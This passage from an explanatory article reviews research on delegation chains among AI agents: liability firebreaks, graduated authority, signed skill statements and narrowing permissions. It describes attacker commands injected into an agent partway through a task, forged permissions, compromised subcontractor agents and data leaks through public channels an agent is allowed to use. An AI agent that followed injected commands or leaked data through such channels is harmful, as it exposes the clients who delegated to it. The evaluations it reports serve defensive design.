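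In a very long chain, the person at the top can't be expected to examine every agent. The paper therefore proposes "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either take full responsibility for everything further down or stop and ask the human for new authority. An agent that takes responsibility is in effect selling insurance, so if the rest of the chain fails one time in ten and a failure costs 100, it has to add at least 10 to its price. Asking the human takes up their attention instead, and the paper warns that people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading them.

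#### Authority and reputation

Under graduated authority, trusted agents work with little supervision, while others face the spending caps and mandatory oversight that the paper proposes for newcomers. If an agent's reputation drops suddenly during a job, the system would cancel its permissions all along the chain.

That would limit the damage from a contractor that has become untrustworthy, but rivals could abuse it. If Dunn's permissions depended on his trust estimate, a rival could stop all his current jobs by inventing complaints about him.

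The paper would replace a single reputation score with signed statements, each about a particular skill or job. After checking a repair, the landlord would sign a statement of when Dunn completed it and to what specification. A client with a slate roof could then look for statements about slate. Such statements have the same advantage as separate records for each kind of task, and the same problem of too few results in each. Gray could also sign a statement from each of the 20 accounts, so the client still has to decide whose signatures to trust.

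*Intelligent AI Delegation* tests none of these proposals. *AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for payments by agents, describes the paper as conceptual, with implementation left open. *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026), which proposes that a system learn how much authority to hand over in each situation, mistakenly calls it a "comprehensive empirical study".

#### Narrower permissions at each step

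Researchers have more directly tested the plan's rule that an agent may pass on only the permissions a subtask needs. Similarly, a manager who gives her assistant a company card would want him to give a clerk a card that works only for this week's train tickets.

In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) built a system that passes limits on scope and spending from one agent to the next. It also compares each request with earlier actions, because two permitted actions can combine into a forbidden one. For example, an agent might be allowed to read a customer list and to send emails, but not to email the list. The evaluation covered 3,154 cases. In one part, Muruaga inserted the attacker's command right after the agent's first legitimate action, so that the result depended on the permission system and not on whether the attacker could trick the model. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) tested whether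 attackers could forge permissions in 200,000 attempts, and measured how much damage a compromised subcontractor could do in randomly generated delegation chains.

Such tests concern what a bad subcontractor can reach, and even perfectly narrow permissions don't prevent poor work. Narrow permissions can stop a subcontractor from sending data to a forbidden address, giving its own helpers more power than it has, or using its access after the client has cancelled the task. But *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that permissions which ignore the content and amount of what an agent sends cannot stop a leak through a channel that the agent is allowed to use and outsiders can see. If the clerk's job is to post travel notices on a public website, somebody has to check the notices for the company's secrets.
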